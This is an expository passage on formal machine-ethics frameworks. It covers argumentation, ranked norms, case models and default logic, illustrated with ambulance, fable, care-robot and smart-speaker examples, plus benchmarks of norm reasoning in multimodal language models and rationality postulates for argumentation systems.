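Scoring is harder in the fable of the ant and the grasshopper than in chess. Work brings no pleasure, so a strict hedonist might recommend a short and merry life. To avoid this conclusion, Bench-Capon uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food is at level 1, communal feasting at level 3 and solitary play at level 5. More basic needs come first, so the insects should work. In winter, the grasshopper's need for food outranks the ant's feast, but feeding idlers every year would undermine the norm of working. He suggests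 the ant might forgive an offence or two before refusing to give food.

An AATS+V represents outcomes and which values they promote, but not by how much. If the only ambulance can reach either one patient or five, both trips promote life and so tie for every audience, although a utilitarian would choose the five. A designer could add "saving the most lives" as a separate value, but something else would have to count the lives before the argument began.

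The machine's decisions also depend on what its graph includes. Bench-Capon imagines that the grasshopper has a gun. If guns are missing from the ant's graph, the ant will refuse her as usual and be shot. John Horty's version of utilitarianism needs no probabilities. It calls an action right unless some alternative does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. This helps when the ant doesn't know which of the listed outcomes will occur, but not when the list is incomplete.

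### Duty

The simplest rule follower is an implicit ethical agent, whose designer has deleted the forbidden moves from its graph. In the fable, the forbidden moves are playing in summer and giving food in winter.

Ranked norms capture more of what deontologists believe. Suppose a hospital's machine could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. A top-ranked norm against killing forbids this, however many lives the killing would save. The norm concerns the machine's own actions, not the number of deaths in the world. To get the same result from an AATS+V, the designer would have to add a value that only the machine's own killings demote.

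These formalisms leave out the source of the norms. Kant tested a principle by asking whether one could will it as a universal law, and John Rawls asked which principles people would choose without knowing their place in society. The designer applies such a test and gives the machine only the resulting norms. The machine also does not obey the moral law for its own sake, as Kant thought people should.

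Bench-Capon notes that if the designer chooses rules for their results, the machine may behave just like a consequentialist one whose designer did the reasoning in advance. Consequentialism and deontology diverge when something unforeseen happens. If the ant follows the rules by refusing the grasshopper, and the grasshopper shoots it, a consequentialist has to call the refusal wrong, though perhaps excusable. A deontologist would say the refusal was right even though it got the ant shot.

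### Virtue

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes virtue ethics as requiring an agent to act and think according to values such as wisdom, bravery and justice. Bench-Capon found few if any machines built on this approach, so he designed one. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) still describes concrete implementations as being at an early stage.

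Bench-Capon treats virtues and vices as preferences between needs:

| Preference | Character |
|---|---|
| One's own less basic need over someone else's more basic one | Selfish |
| Someone else's more basic need over one's own less basic one | Altruistic |
| Someone else's less basic need over one's own more basic one | Sacrificial |

An ethical machine must be altruistic, must not be selfish, and may be self-sacrificing. In the fable, playing all summer is imprudent if the insect risks starvation, and selfish if it counts on a worker to give up the feast. In winter, refusing the insect food shows justice and giving it a second chance shows tolerance, and either choice is acceptable on this account.

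The machine generates arguments from an AATS+V and evaluates them with a ranking that contains none of the vices. It can also accept arguments from others. For example, the grasshopper can tell the ant about her gun, and the ant can take this into account even though its own graph doesn't include guns.

This design captures stable priorities but leaves out much of what makes virtue distinctive. In Greek philosophy, a virtuous person needs practical wisdom to weigh different moral reasons in each situation. The design replaces that wisdom with a fixed ranking. The machine also acts according to its values without thinking or feeling as a virtuous person would. Bench-Capon concedes that his method is somewhat like consequentialism, because it works out the effects of each action and then ranks them.

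### Which approach suits which machine?

Bench-Capon concludes that each approach suits a different kind of system. Rules are adequate for small, predictable systems, such as an electronic market that offers traders only legal moves. Consequentialism suits larger problems that are as well defined as chess. His version of virtue ethics is for problems the designer can't fully anticipate, but it requires many more judgements about risk and probability.

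He also thinks the virtuous machine can explain its mistakes best. Suppose a chess program can either force a draw or play on and probably lose, but its team needs a win. If a consequentialist program takes the draw, its only explanation is that it maximised its expected result. Someone could give the virtuous program an argument about the team's needs, and if it still took the draw, its ranking would show that it had put its own record above those needs.

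This advantage seems to come from argumentation rather than from virtue ethics. A consequentialist machine could also accept arguments from outside, and Bench-Capon acknowledges that a designer can present norms as arguments. He compared three designs, and pairing them differently with theories might have produced a different winner.

### How much property is a life worth?

Suppose an ambulance can save a few seconds by driving through a £200,000 glasshouse, which would cut the patient's risk of dying by one in a million. If life ranks above property, the ambulance should drive through it, even if the glasshouse is worth a thousand times as much. Even at £200,000, destroying it amounts to paying £200 billion for each life saved.

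If the city instead values preventing a death at £2 million, removing this risk is worth £2 and the ambulance should go round. If the shortcut reduced the risk of death by 20 percentage points, that reduction would be worth £400,000 and the ambulance should drive through.

A designer could keep the strict ranking and ignore risks of death below one in 100,000. But if each of a million journeys added a one-in-a-million risk, the machine would ignore all of these risks, even though together they would cause about one death on average.

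Weights also have a drawback. If they value a life at £2 million, the ambulance should let a patient die to save a glasshouse worth £3 million. Many deontologists would consider this a good reason to keep the strict ranking.

### Degrees, sets and whole cases

One remedy is to record the degree to which each argument promotes its value. Each value also gets a weight, and an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument has a higher product of weight and degree than its attacker. The city made this calculation for the glasshouse. An AATS+V doesn't include these numbers, so the designer has to find them elsewhere.

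Another remedy is to let an argument promote a set of values. The Jiminy does this, but under its democratic rule one high-ranking value outweighs any number of lower-ranking ones. Sets therefore help only if the designer also changes how the machine compares them.

Verheij (2016), in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, ranks whole cases instead. A case model is a finite list of cases, no two of which can both be true, ranked from best to worst with ties allowed. An argument from φ to ψ is presumptively valid if ψ holds in at least one of the highest-ranked cases where φ holds. His driving example has three cases, from highest to lowest:

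1. The car continues normally.
2. There is a risk of collision, and the car stops abruptly.
3. There is a risk of collision with someone close behind, and the car brakes carefully.

If the only information is that there is a risk of collision, case 2 ranks highest and the car should stop abruptly. If someone is also close behind, only case 3 fits and the car should brake carefully.

For the glasshouse, a designer could rank driving through above going round when the risk to the patient is large, and reverse the order when it is tiny. No fixed ranking of life and property gives both results. A designer can also derive this qualitative order from numerical scores, and any such order can be written as numbers. But scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as 300, 2 and 1, so the order doesn't show how much better one case is than another. The list of cases can also get long, because ten yes-or-no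 facts allow 1,024 combinations.

### A patient refuses medicine

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) puts weights on facts but not on principles. In assumption-based argumentation, the rules have no exceptions and only the assumptions, which in this paper are ethical principles, can be attacked. An argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions.

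In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The risk to her health has a weight of 7 out of 10, and her refusal has a weight of 9 because she is very reluctant. There are four rules:

- If she is at risk and the robot should act beneficently, give the medicine.
- If she refuses and the robot should respect autonomy, withhold it.
- Giving medicine to someone who refuses it is contrary to respecting autonomy.
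- Withholding medicine from someone at risk is contrary to acting beneficently.

An argument has the same weight as the weakest fact it uses, so the argument for giving the medicine has a weight of 7 and the argument for withholding it has a weight of 9. Each principle's attack on the other uses both facts, so both attacks have a weight of 7.

The user sets an "inconsistency budget", which limits the weight of the attacks that the program may ignore. The stable extensions are:

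| Principles kept | Actions supported | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Give | 0 |
| Autonomy | Withhold | 0 |
| Both | Give and withhold | 7 |

The last extension keeps both principles, but the robot can't take both actions. Baldi and colleagues weakly recommend withholding the medicine because its weight is 9 and the other action's is 7. A person can overrule this recommendation, and they want the program to clarify the conflict for people rather than settle it.

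Comparing 9 with 7 treats a point of reluctance as equal to a point of physical risk. This still comes close to weighing autonomy against beneficence, which they wanted to avoid doing in advance. If a clinic used a stricter scale and gave the same refusal a 6, the program would favour giving the medicine. The patient's reduced mental capacity also adds to her risk score but doesn't reduce the weight of her refusal, although most doctors would want to know whether she was capable of deciding.

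### Can weak reasons add up?

The penalty for ignoring both attacks in this example is 7, not 14, because the program counts only the heaviest attack it ignores, however many it ignores. The general definition allows other ways of combining weights, and Baldi and colleagues are implementing some. They contrast their work with MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser by Michael and Susan Anderson and a colleague, which scores each action by a weighted sum of how well it satisfies each duty.

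Value-based frameworks don't add reasons together either. Suppose someone in the park has sprained an ankle, and the audience ranks the patient's comfort above keeping promises, quiet and the state of the lawn. Each of the three arguments against admitting the ambulance fails separately, so the ambulance is admitted. If comfort had a weight of 5 and the other values had weights of 3, 2 and 2, adding the weights would keep the ambulance out, by 7 to 5. A designer could avoid numbers by combining the three arguments into one and ranking the combination, but ten values have 1,023 possible combinations.

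Adding weights can also give the wrong result. If the city made its promise in order to protect the residents' quiet, counting both the promise and the quiet partly counts the same thing twice. Reasons can also interact. Heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go.

### Moral particularism

Moral particularists think that a consideration may count for an act in one case and against it in another, so general principles cannot capture morality. The fun of a game is a reason to play it, for example, but a bully's enjoyment makes the bullying worse. A consideration can also stop being a reason. In an example from Jonathan Dancy, someone borrows a book from a friend and then learns that the friend stole it from a library. Dancy thinks that having borrowed it from the friend is now no reason at all to give it back to him.

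Horty replies with default logic. In his account, as Thomason (2012), reviewing *Reasons as Defaults*, explains, a reason is the premise of a default rule that the reasoner uses. Dancy's example needs three rules:

- δ₁: If you borrowed a book from someone, return it to that person.
- δ₂: If a book belongs to a library, return it to the library.
- δ₃: If the lender stole the book, disregard δ₁.

If δ₁ and δ₂ are the only rules and δ₂ ranks higher, the book should go to the library, but there is still an outweighed reason to return it to the friend. Adding δ₃ excludes δ₁, which removes that reason, as Dancy wants. For the bully, a designer could exclude the usual rule that fun counts in favour of an action and add a rule against enjoying someone else's suffering. General rules can therefore produce reasons that vary from case to case, so such variation doesn't prove that there are no principles.

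A particularist can answer that the exclusions have exceptions too. Suppose the librarian wants the friend to return the book himself and apologise. Then having borrowed the book from the friend is a reason to give it back to him after all, so the designer needs a fourth rule that excludes δ₃. The particularist will say that people judge each case directly and write the rules afterwards. Thomason raises a problem that strengthens this reply. He doubts that anyone has a good theory of how a reasoner learns defaults, or of how it distinguishes evidence against a default from an exception to it. If every counterexample could be an exception, a reasoner could never learn from experience that a default was wrong.

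Particularism also has difficulty explaining why pain has deeper moral importance than the colour of someone's shoelaces, since it allows that anything can be a reason in the right context. Some particularists reply that pain is a default reason, which counts unless something about the case prevents it. *Turning on default reasons* (2007) argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are implausible or don't solve the problem. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Vayrynen 2004) argues that how widely default reasons hold depends on what the world happens to be like, so they do not support particularism over its rivals.

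An AATS+V can represent some of this variation without extra rules, because the same action can promote a value in one state and demote it in another. But promoting a value always counts in favour of an action, so a designer would have to avoid labelling the bully's enjoyment as pleasure. Verheij's case models are closer to particularism because they rank each case as a whole. For the same reason, they offer little guidance about cases they don't include.

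### Values that cannot be compared

Suppose a fire threatens a medieval church and a meadow of rare orchids, and the only fire engine can save just one. The council can't say whether heritage or nature matters more. If the two were exactly equal, any small extra benefit should settle the question, so £50 in the church's collection box would be enough reason to save the church. If £50 plainly makes no difference, the values are incomparable rather than equal.

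Bench-Capon's value-based framework gives the right result here. The council has not ranked heritage and nature, so the arguments for the church and the meadow defeat each other. The argument about the £50 promotes property. If nature outranks property, that argument's attack on the argument for the meadow fails, and the tie remains.

Numerical scores can't represent options as incomparable. If the church and the meadow have the same score, and adding £50 to the church raises its score, the church with £50 scores higher than the meadow. Verheij's case models have the same problem, because he requires every pair of cases to be either ranked or tied. Unlike a strict ranking, scores can take amounts into account, but only by making all options comparable.

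Thomason describes two ways that Horty derives obligations when there are several extensions. If an obligation needs support from only one extension, the fire crew ought to save the church and also ought to save the meadow. If it needs support from every extension, the crew has no obligation to save either in particular. Thomason thinks both are viable accounts of what "ought" means but that neither determines which plan an agent should adopt. The crew still has to act, so a designer has to add a further procedure, such as asking a person or choosing at random.

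### Are the formalisms neutral?

The formalisms are neutral between ethical theories in the limited sense that a designer can reproduce any list of verdicts with enough norms or labels. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) treats the theories themselves as values. It labels 17 arguments about a driving dilemma with deontology, consequentialism or both, and then ranks the two theories. Seven of the arguments are acceptable whichever theory ranks higher, including the argument that breaking the law is sometimes moral.

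Ranking deontology and consequentialism could help someone who is unsure which theory is right, but it doesn't represent a committed supporter of either. An audience that ranks deontology first treats good results as a reason to break a rule when no duty opposes it, which a strict Kantian would not. An audience that ranks consequentialism first accepts some arguments from duty, whereas an act utilitarian thinks duties carry no weight apart from their results.

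The formalisms best suit a pluralist theory like Ross's, in which several kinds of reason hold by default and can override one another. A theory with a single ultimate principle fits only after someone has applied that principle outside the formalism, by adding up welfare or testing the rule. Ranked norms also suit deontologists better, while state graphs suit consequentialists, so designers who choose a formalism for its speed or simplicity are making a moral choice too. A utilitarian should object to any strict ranking, and a Kantian to any table of weights, whatever the ranks or weights are.

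## What must the machine perceive and represent before it can reason?

Value-based argumentation and ranked norms both start from a description of the situation, and neither checks that the description is accurate. Depending on the formalism, a designer may have to supply a vocabulary, a set of true brute facts, the available actions, a model of their effects, and the values each effect promotes or demotes.

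### One rescue, five errors

Someone has collapsed beside the lake. An ambulance on a call is at the park gate, and children are running a race along the only path. The gate ranks life above enjoyment. If its model is accurate, it should stop the race over the loudspeaker and then open, which spoils the children's fun but puts nobody's life at risk. Each row of this table introduces a single error:

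| What the designer supplies | Error | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | It has no term for people on the path | Opens at once, because it cannot represent the danger |
| Brute facts | The camera takes the ambulance for a delivery van | Stays shut |
| Actions | The loudspeaker is missing from the list | Has a tie between opening at once and staying shut, which both risk a life |
| Causal model | Children always clear the path when they hear a siren | Opens at once, to spare the race |
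| Value labels | Driving through the race demotes enjoyment but not life | Treats opening at once as no worse than stopping the race first |

The ranking is reasonable in every row, and the program applies it correctly.

An AATS+V, the state graph with value labels, needs all five inputs. Ranked norms may need only the vocabulary and the facts, but they can depend on unrecorded assumptions about what an action will achieve. Whoever wrote "in an emergency, open the gate" assumed that opening the gate helps. If the bridge to the lake has collapsed, that assumption fails, but the norm still applies.

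The Jiminy, the adviser that combines stakeholders' norms, gets its list of actions from the machine's own planner. Liao and colleagues give the example of a smart house that manages a hospital and detects smoke. The house can sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station, and the Jiminy recommends the alarm if every stakeholder's norms favour it. If the planner never proposes shutting off the oxygen supply, the Jiminy cannot recommend it, even if a norm requires it.

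### From a microphone to a threat to society

A smart speaker's microphone records changes in air pressure, and a speech recogniser converts them into words with some degree of confidence. Because the logic accepts only facts, a designer must choose a cut-off, say 90%, above which "a man said he would blow up the station" enters the context as a brute fact. The logic then treats a statement recognised with 91% confidence the same as one recognised with 99.9%. A constitutive norm may then classify the statement as a threat, which is an institutional fact, and a regulative norm may require the smart speaker to report threats.

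If the man really said he would "show up at the station", an engineer needs to improve the speech recogniser. If he was rehearsing a play, the transcript is correct but the classification is wrong, so the people who wrote the constitutive norm need to revise it.

The Jiminy's smart speaker example skips the classification. Liao and colleagues enter "the data indicates a potential critical danger to society" as a brute fact. They concede in a footnote that whether something legally constitutes a threat is an institutional fact open to debate, and say they simplified it to keep the example short. That is reasonable in an illustration, but this fact triggers both the user's norm about reporting and the manufacturer's demand for data, and it also makes the law prevail over the user. No stakeholder can contest it, because all the stakeholders share one set of brute facts and arguments from constitutive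 or regulative norms cannot defeat a brute fact.

Suppose the designers enter only the man's words and the fact that he is rehearsing. The manufacturer's norm is that describing a planned attack counts as a threat, and the user's norm is that lines from a play do not. The arguments from these norms defeat each other, which leaves the Jiminy with two recommendations, one to report the man and one to protect his privacy. This result reflects a real disagreement, though it is less convenient than a single answer.

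Liao and colleagues call a clash between institutional facts a normative conflict rather than a moral dilemma. In their example, one stakeholder wants to call the police about a blasphemous conversation. An opponent could point out that the device detected children's voices, so the speakers may not be adults. She could also deny that the conversation counts as blasphemy, or that the country has any goal of reporting it. If a designer had entered "blasphemy" as a brute fact, the opponent could no longer dispute that classification.

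### When is a situation morally sensitive?

The machine also needs to determine when to consult the Jiminy. Liao and colleagues propose a quick test. Let K be the context, Rʳ the regulative norms, Rᶜ the constitutive norms, and bd(r) the set of conditions of norm r. Then K is morally sensitive if and only if:

bd(r) ⊆ K for some r in Rʳ ∪ Rᶜ

In other words, the brute facts must satisfy every condition of at least one of these norms. Otherwise, the machine follows its ordinary program.

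In the smart speaker example, the quick test for moral sensitivity is always positive, so it saves no time. The law's norm that the speaker should comply with the law has only one condition, that the manufacturer made the speaker. This is true from the day the speaker leaves the factory, and in the paper's worked example, it is enough to make a situation morally sensitive. Even a request for a song at noon is therefore morally sensitive. The manufacturer's registration in Norway has the same effect, because it is the only condition of a constitutive norm.

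A designer could separate permanent facts from facts about the occasion, and count a norm only if at least one of its conditions concerns the occasion. The speaker could then play the song without consulting the Jiminy. But if someone asks for the song at 3 a.m., playing it may break a local noise rule, and the revised test would miss this unless a stakeholder had written that rule as a separate norm. The Jiminy's language represents "comply with the law" as a single proposition, which doesn't specify which actions comply.

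The revised test would also miss anything that no norm mentions. If nobody wrote a norm about falls, the speaker may go on playing the radio when an elderly user falls and calls for help. People often notice that something is morally important before they know of any rule about it.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes this ability as picking out the morally relevant facts from a noisy, unprepared situation. It proposes checking whether a language model identifies substantially the same relevant features in two descriptions that differ only in irrelevant details. Adding a barking dog and a football score to the description of the fall, for example, should make no difference. The Jiminy's test is perfectly stable in this sense, since extra facts can't stop K from containing a norm's conditions, but this is of little use if the vocabulary has no word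 for a fall.

### An eldercare robot that learned from ethicists

The formalisms described so far mostly rely on people to write the value labels or priorities directly. Michael and Susan Anderson and a colleague built an eldercare robot that learns some of this information from examples. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) formalizes the robot's knowledge and turns its decisions into arguments.

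The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions:

- **Battery:** low battery, fully charged.
- **Medication:** reminder time, reminded, refused medication.
- **Contact with the patient:** no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged.
- **Warnings:** warned, ignored warning.

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take her medication, engage her if she has been still for too long, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its waiting position to seek a task.

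The designers represent ethics through features of actions, such as harm and good, and the robot has a duty to minimise or maximise each feature. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do her good, minimise non-interaction, respect her autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility.

The robot chooses an action in three steps:

1. It uses its sensors and initial input to set each perception to true or false.
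2. A decision tree, which a program built from examples supplied by the project's ethicist, scores each action on each duty. The scores run from 2 (satisfies it a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot).
3. A learned principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them from most to least preferable.

The principle comes from judgements about pairs of actions. The designers used only cases in which ethicists agreed on the relevant features, the scores and the better action. For each duty i, the difference Δdᵢ is the first action's score minus the second's. A clause u sets a minimum uᵢ for each difference and accepts a pair if Δdᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every duty. The first action is preferable if at least one clause accepts the pair. The program GenEth starts with the lowest possible minimums, then raises some of them until no clause accepts a pair in which the ethicists preferred the second action. It ensures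 that at least one clause still accepts each pair in which they preferred the first. The resulting principle has ten clauses.

Suppose that it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The battery is full and the other perceptions are false. The scores are:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Minimising harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
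| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All the scores for the other two duties are 0. Warning her is preferable to notifying the overseer because it intrudes less on her autonomy and is otherwise equal. Compared with leaving her alone and seeking another task, warning her scores 1 more on readiness, 2 more on minimising harm, 2 less on doing good and 1 less on autonomy. This comparison satisfies a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 on minimising harm and allows a disadvantage of up to 2 on doing good. The robot therefore warns her.

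The same clause sets the minimum for autonomy at −4, the lowest difference the scale allows, so a one-point advantage in minimising harm justifies any loss of autonomy if the clause's other minimums are met. The ethicists may not have meant to endorse this. GenEth raises a minimum only when it needs to exclude a pair, so −4 may mean only that no training case required a limit on that duty.

### Arguments from the robot's scores

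Liao and colleagues build two kinds of argument from this information. An action argument assumes that an action's ethical consequences are acceptable and concludes that the robot should perform it. They construct one for each action that satisfies at least one duty (warning, notifying, seeking a task and charging). The second kind uses a clause of the principle to conclude that if one action's consequences are acceptable, another's are not. One of the six arguments of this kind concludes that if the consequences of warning are acceptable, those of charging are not.

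Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The only extension contains it and the three arguments that use it against the other actions. A relative who asks why the robot didn't leave the patient alone can therefore see the relevant clause and both sets of scores. She may also want to know why leaving her mother alone scores −1 for minimising harm, but these arguments don't explain the scores. Liao and colleagues also leave for later the connection between each clause and the cases GenEth learned it from.

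The vocabulary is a more basic limitation. If the patient says that she will take the tablet after lunch, the robot has to record either a refusal or no refusal. If she refuses because she has just taken a double dose, the robot has no perception for that reason, so it uses the same scores and issues the same warning as for any other refusal. Adding perceptions would help, but the decision tree already has to supply 42 scores, one for each pairing of six actions with seven duties, for every combination of the ten perceptions. That makes 43,008 scores, although some combinations, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged, should never occur.

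### Arguments about what is the case

Faulty sensors could still report that impossible combination, and the original robot treats all its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues therefore let the robot argue about them. In their example, the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. There are three rules:

- If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
- If the battery is fully charged and not abnormal, it is not low.
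- The battery is abnormal.

The abnormality defeats the argument from the full charge, so the robot accepts that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 for readiness instead of 1, but the robot still puts the warning first.

This result depends on the rules treating the two readings differently. If the first rule also required a normal battery, the abnormality would defeat both arguments. Nothing would then attack either reading, and the robot would accept that its battery was both low and fully charged. If the robot had no evidence of an abnormality, the original rules would produce a tie. Arguments about facts can resolve conflicts between sensors only if someone knows how the sensors fail.

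These arguments also don't measure how likely each reading is. Probabilistic argumentation does, in one version by giving each argument a probability of being present. In the earlier example of the cancelled call, C (the dispatcher has cancelled it) attacks B (the vehicle is an ambulance on a call), which attacks A (the vehicle must stay out). Suppose A is certainly present, and B and C are present independently with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. B is accepted only when it is present and C is absent, so its probability of acceptance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A is accepted otherwise, with probability 0.28.

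The assumption of independence may be wrong, because one faulty radio could affect the evidence for both B and C. The number of possible frameworks doubles with each uncertain argument, so 20 uncertain arguments produce more than a million frameworks. Another version assigns degrees of belief directly to arguments, and typically requires that if belief in an attacker is above 0.5, belief in its target is at most 0.5.

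Whether 0.72 is enough to open the gate depends on how bad each mistake would be. If shutting out a genuine ambulance is ten times as bad as admitting another vehicle, the gate should open whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### Open texture

Even if the camera identifies a mobility scooter with complete certainty, the gate still has to determine whether a mobility scooter is a vehicle. Hart called this kind of vagueness "open texture". *Metis AI* (2026) also discusses the philosopher W. B. Gallie's "essentially contested concepts", such as justice and fairness, whose correct application people can legitimately dispute endlessly. "Harm" raises similar difficulties, since doctors may agree on exactly how a painful truth will make a patient feel and still disagree about whether telling her harms her. The eldercare robot's scores already contain answers to such questions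 before the argument begins.

Legislators sometimes use vague words deliberately. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), words like "reasonable" and "fair" give courts discretion, and nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. If so, constitutive norms can cover some clear examples of reasonable behaviour but can't define it.

A program can handle a vague word by computing the result for each of its possible meanings. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic-programming tool for legal decisions that does this to distinguish robbery from snatch theft. The distinction depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can describe objectively. The tool produces a separate set of conclusions for each level of adherence. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, a user can add a constraint that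 eliminates some of these levels.

The gate could use both a narrow meaning of "vehicle" (anything licensed for the road) and a broad one (anything with a motor). A lorry must stay out under either meaning, so the gate can exclude it whichever is right. A mobility scooter is excluded only under the broad meaning, so the gate should refer the case to a person. This limits the questions people have to answer, but someone still has to choose which meanings to include.

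Courts have already interpreted many vague words. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to extract judges' reasons for deciding whether, for example, a place is a "dwelling", and to write an interpretation of the concept. Experts can also test definitions themselves. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents the LogiKEy method, in which they use automated reasoning tools to explore the consequences of different readings. According to the paper, this does not eliminate open texture.

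*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a program may be able to verify the structure of such reasoning, for example by checking whether a judge who balances constitutional rights has discussed all the rights affected. This check would detect that a judge had forgotten about privacy, but not that the judge had given it too little weight.

### Can learned perception supply the facts?

Language models, and multimodal models that also accept images, can describe a scene without anyone first defining "queue" or "litter". This makes them an obvious source of brute and institutional facts.

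*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five multimodal models on five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o wrote six stories for each norm and drew each story as a four-panel comic strip. In two of the six, someone obeys the norm and is either praised or not. In three, someone breaks it and is ignored, gently advised or scolded. In the last, someone scolds both the offender and the bystanders who did nothing, which enforces a metanorm, a norm about responding to violations. The models answered eight questions about every story and every strip, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it.

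| | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (best) | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (worst) | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five | 95.33% | 83.58% |

Each format had 1,200 answers, so the averages correspond to about 56 errors on text and 197 on comic strips. The metanorm stories were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% across the two formats.

Two of the paper's authors set the correct answers. Outside evaluators checked answers for two of the five norms and agreed with nearly all of them. Newer models may well do better. But the test was easier than a real park in one respect, because each story was about a single norm, whereas most of what a camera records has no moral significance. Errors also accumulate, so a robot that needed ten independent answers of this kind would get all ten right about 62% of the time at the average accuracy for text, and 17% of the time at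 the average for comic strips.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the relevant norm when they don't also have to solve the problem of vision. For example, someone asks for a mug when both clean and dirty ones are nearby. A person serving drinks probably wants a clean one, but a person washing up wants a dirty one. The researchers wrote 120 scenes by hand and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object won or tied the vote, then used a program to generate 9,000 variations.

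Across twelve models, accuracy averaged about 44%. Adding a precise logical description of each scene made almost no difference on average. Adding a list of the norms as well raised the average to 70.51%, and GPT-4.1 improved from 59.62% to 99.6%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write norms down explicitly, because the strongest models could apply norms they hadn't inferred.

The 99.6% may reflect success at following the listed norms more than at matching human judgement. Depending on the norm, people selected the expected object and nothing else in only 31% to 65% of responses. For five of the nine norm categories, people agreed with each other slightly less than would be expected by chance. The descriptions also state which mugs are dirty, but a robot in a kitchen would have to find that out for itself.

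*NormViz* (2026) tests vision and norms together by asking 21 models whether the behaviour in an image is acceptable in a particular country. Some images come in pairs that differ only in one culturally relevant detail, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. All the models did very poorly on these pairs. They generally did better when given information they would otherwise have had to extract from the image, which suggests that perception causes many of the errors.

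The designers of a park gate could test its camera with similar pairs. Switching off the ambulance's flashing lights should change the gate's confidence that there is an emergency, because the ambulance might no longer be answering a call, but repainting the ambulance green should leave that confidence unchanged.

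## By what criteria should such a system be judged?

Even if the gate's camera passes tests like these, so that the reasoning starts from the right facts, the gate's conclusions could contradict one another, arrive too late or be morally terrible. Researchers have good tests for contradictions and delays. Morally terrible conclusions are much harder to test for, and a system can reach them while passing nearly every other test.

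### A married bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, show how a program can accept contradictory conclusions without detecting the contradiction. In their example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, which suggests that he is married, but he also often stays out late with his friends, which suggests that he is a bachelor. Both inferences are defeasible. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

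Caminada and Amgoud tried this example on ASPIC, an argumentation system they had helped develop. ASPIC builds an argument that John has a wife and an argument that he does not, and these defeat each other. But nothing defeats the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, because neither statement is literally the negation of the other. The grounded extension contains both of the latter arguments, so the system's conclusions include that John is married and that he is a bachelor, while whether he has a wife is undecided.

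The same thing can happen with duties. Suppose an emergency is a reason to admit an ambulance and a race is a reason to keep the path clear. Admitting the ambulance always requires opening the gate, and keeping the path clear always requires leaving the gate shut. The program will accept both duties and reach no conclusion about the gate.

Caminada and Amgoud propose three "rationality postulates" to rule out such results:

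| Postulate | Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consistency | No statement is accepted together with its negation | The output contains a plain contradiction |
| Closure | If the conditions of a strict rule are accepted, so is its conclusion | Conclusions that should follow are missing |
| Indirect consistency | Adding everything the strict rules imply produces no contradiction | People who reason further from the output contradict themselves |

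Each requirement applies to every extension and to the conclusions that all the extensions share. A system that satisfies the first two also satisfies the third. ASPIC satisfied only the first, as did Donald Nute's defeasible logic, an ancestor of the defeasible deontic logic used in the ambulance and fine examples.

A system that checks only pairs of arguments for hidden conflicts can miss a conflict among three statements. Caminada and Amgoud found this flaw in Prakken and Sartor's system, which handles the John example correctly. For example, one argument may support sending an ambulance to Ann and another may support sending one to Ben, when it is a fact that only one ambulance is free. Any two of these statements are compatible, so the system accepts all three.

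Caminada and Amgoud's repair has two parts. First, the program adds reversed versions of each strict rule. For example, from "a married man has a wife" it adds "a man without a wife is not married". For a rule φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, each reversed version replaces one condition φᵢ with ¬ψ and concludes ¬φᵢ. The argument that John is a bachelor now leads to an argument that he is not married, and the argument that he is married leads to one that he is not a bachelor. The grounded extension then contains only the facts about the ring and the late nights.

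Second, an argument may attack another only at a defeasible step. Without this restriction, "married" and "bachelor" could still appear together in a preferred extension, because each could defend itself by contradicting the argument against it. With the restriction, there are two preferred extensions, one in which John is married with a wife and another in which he is a bachelor without a wife.

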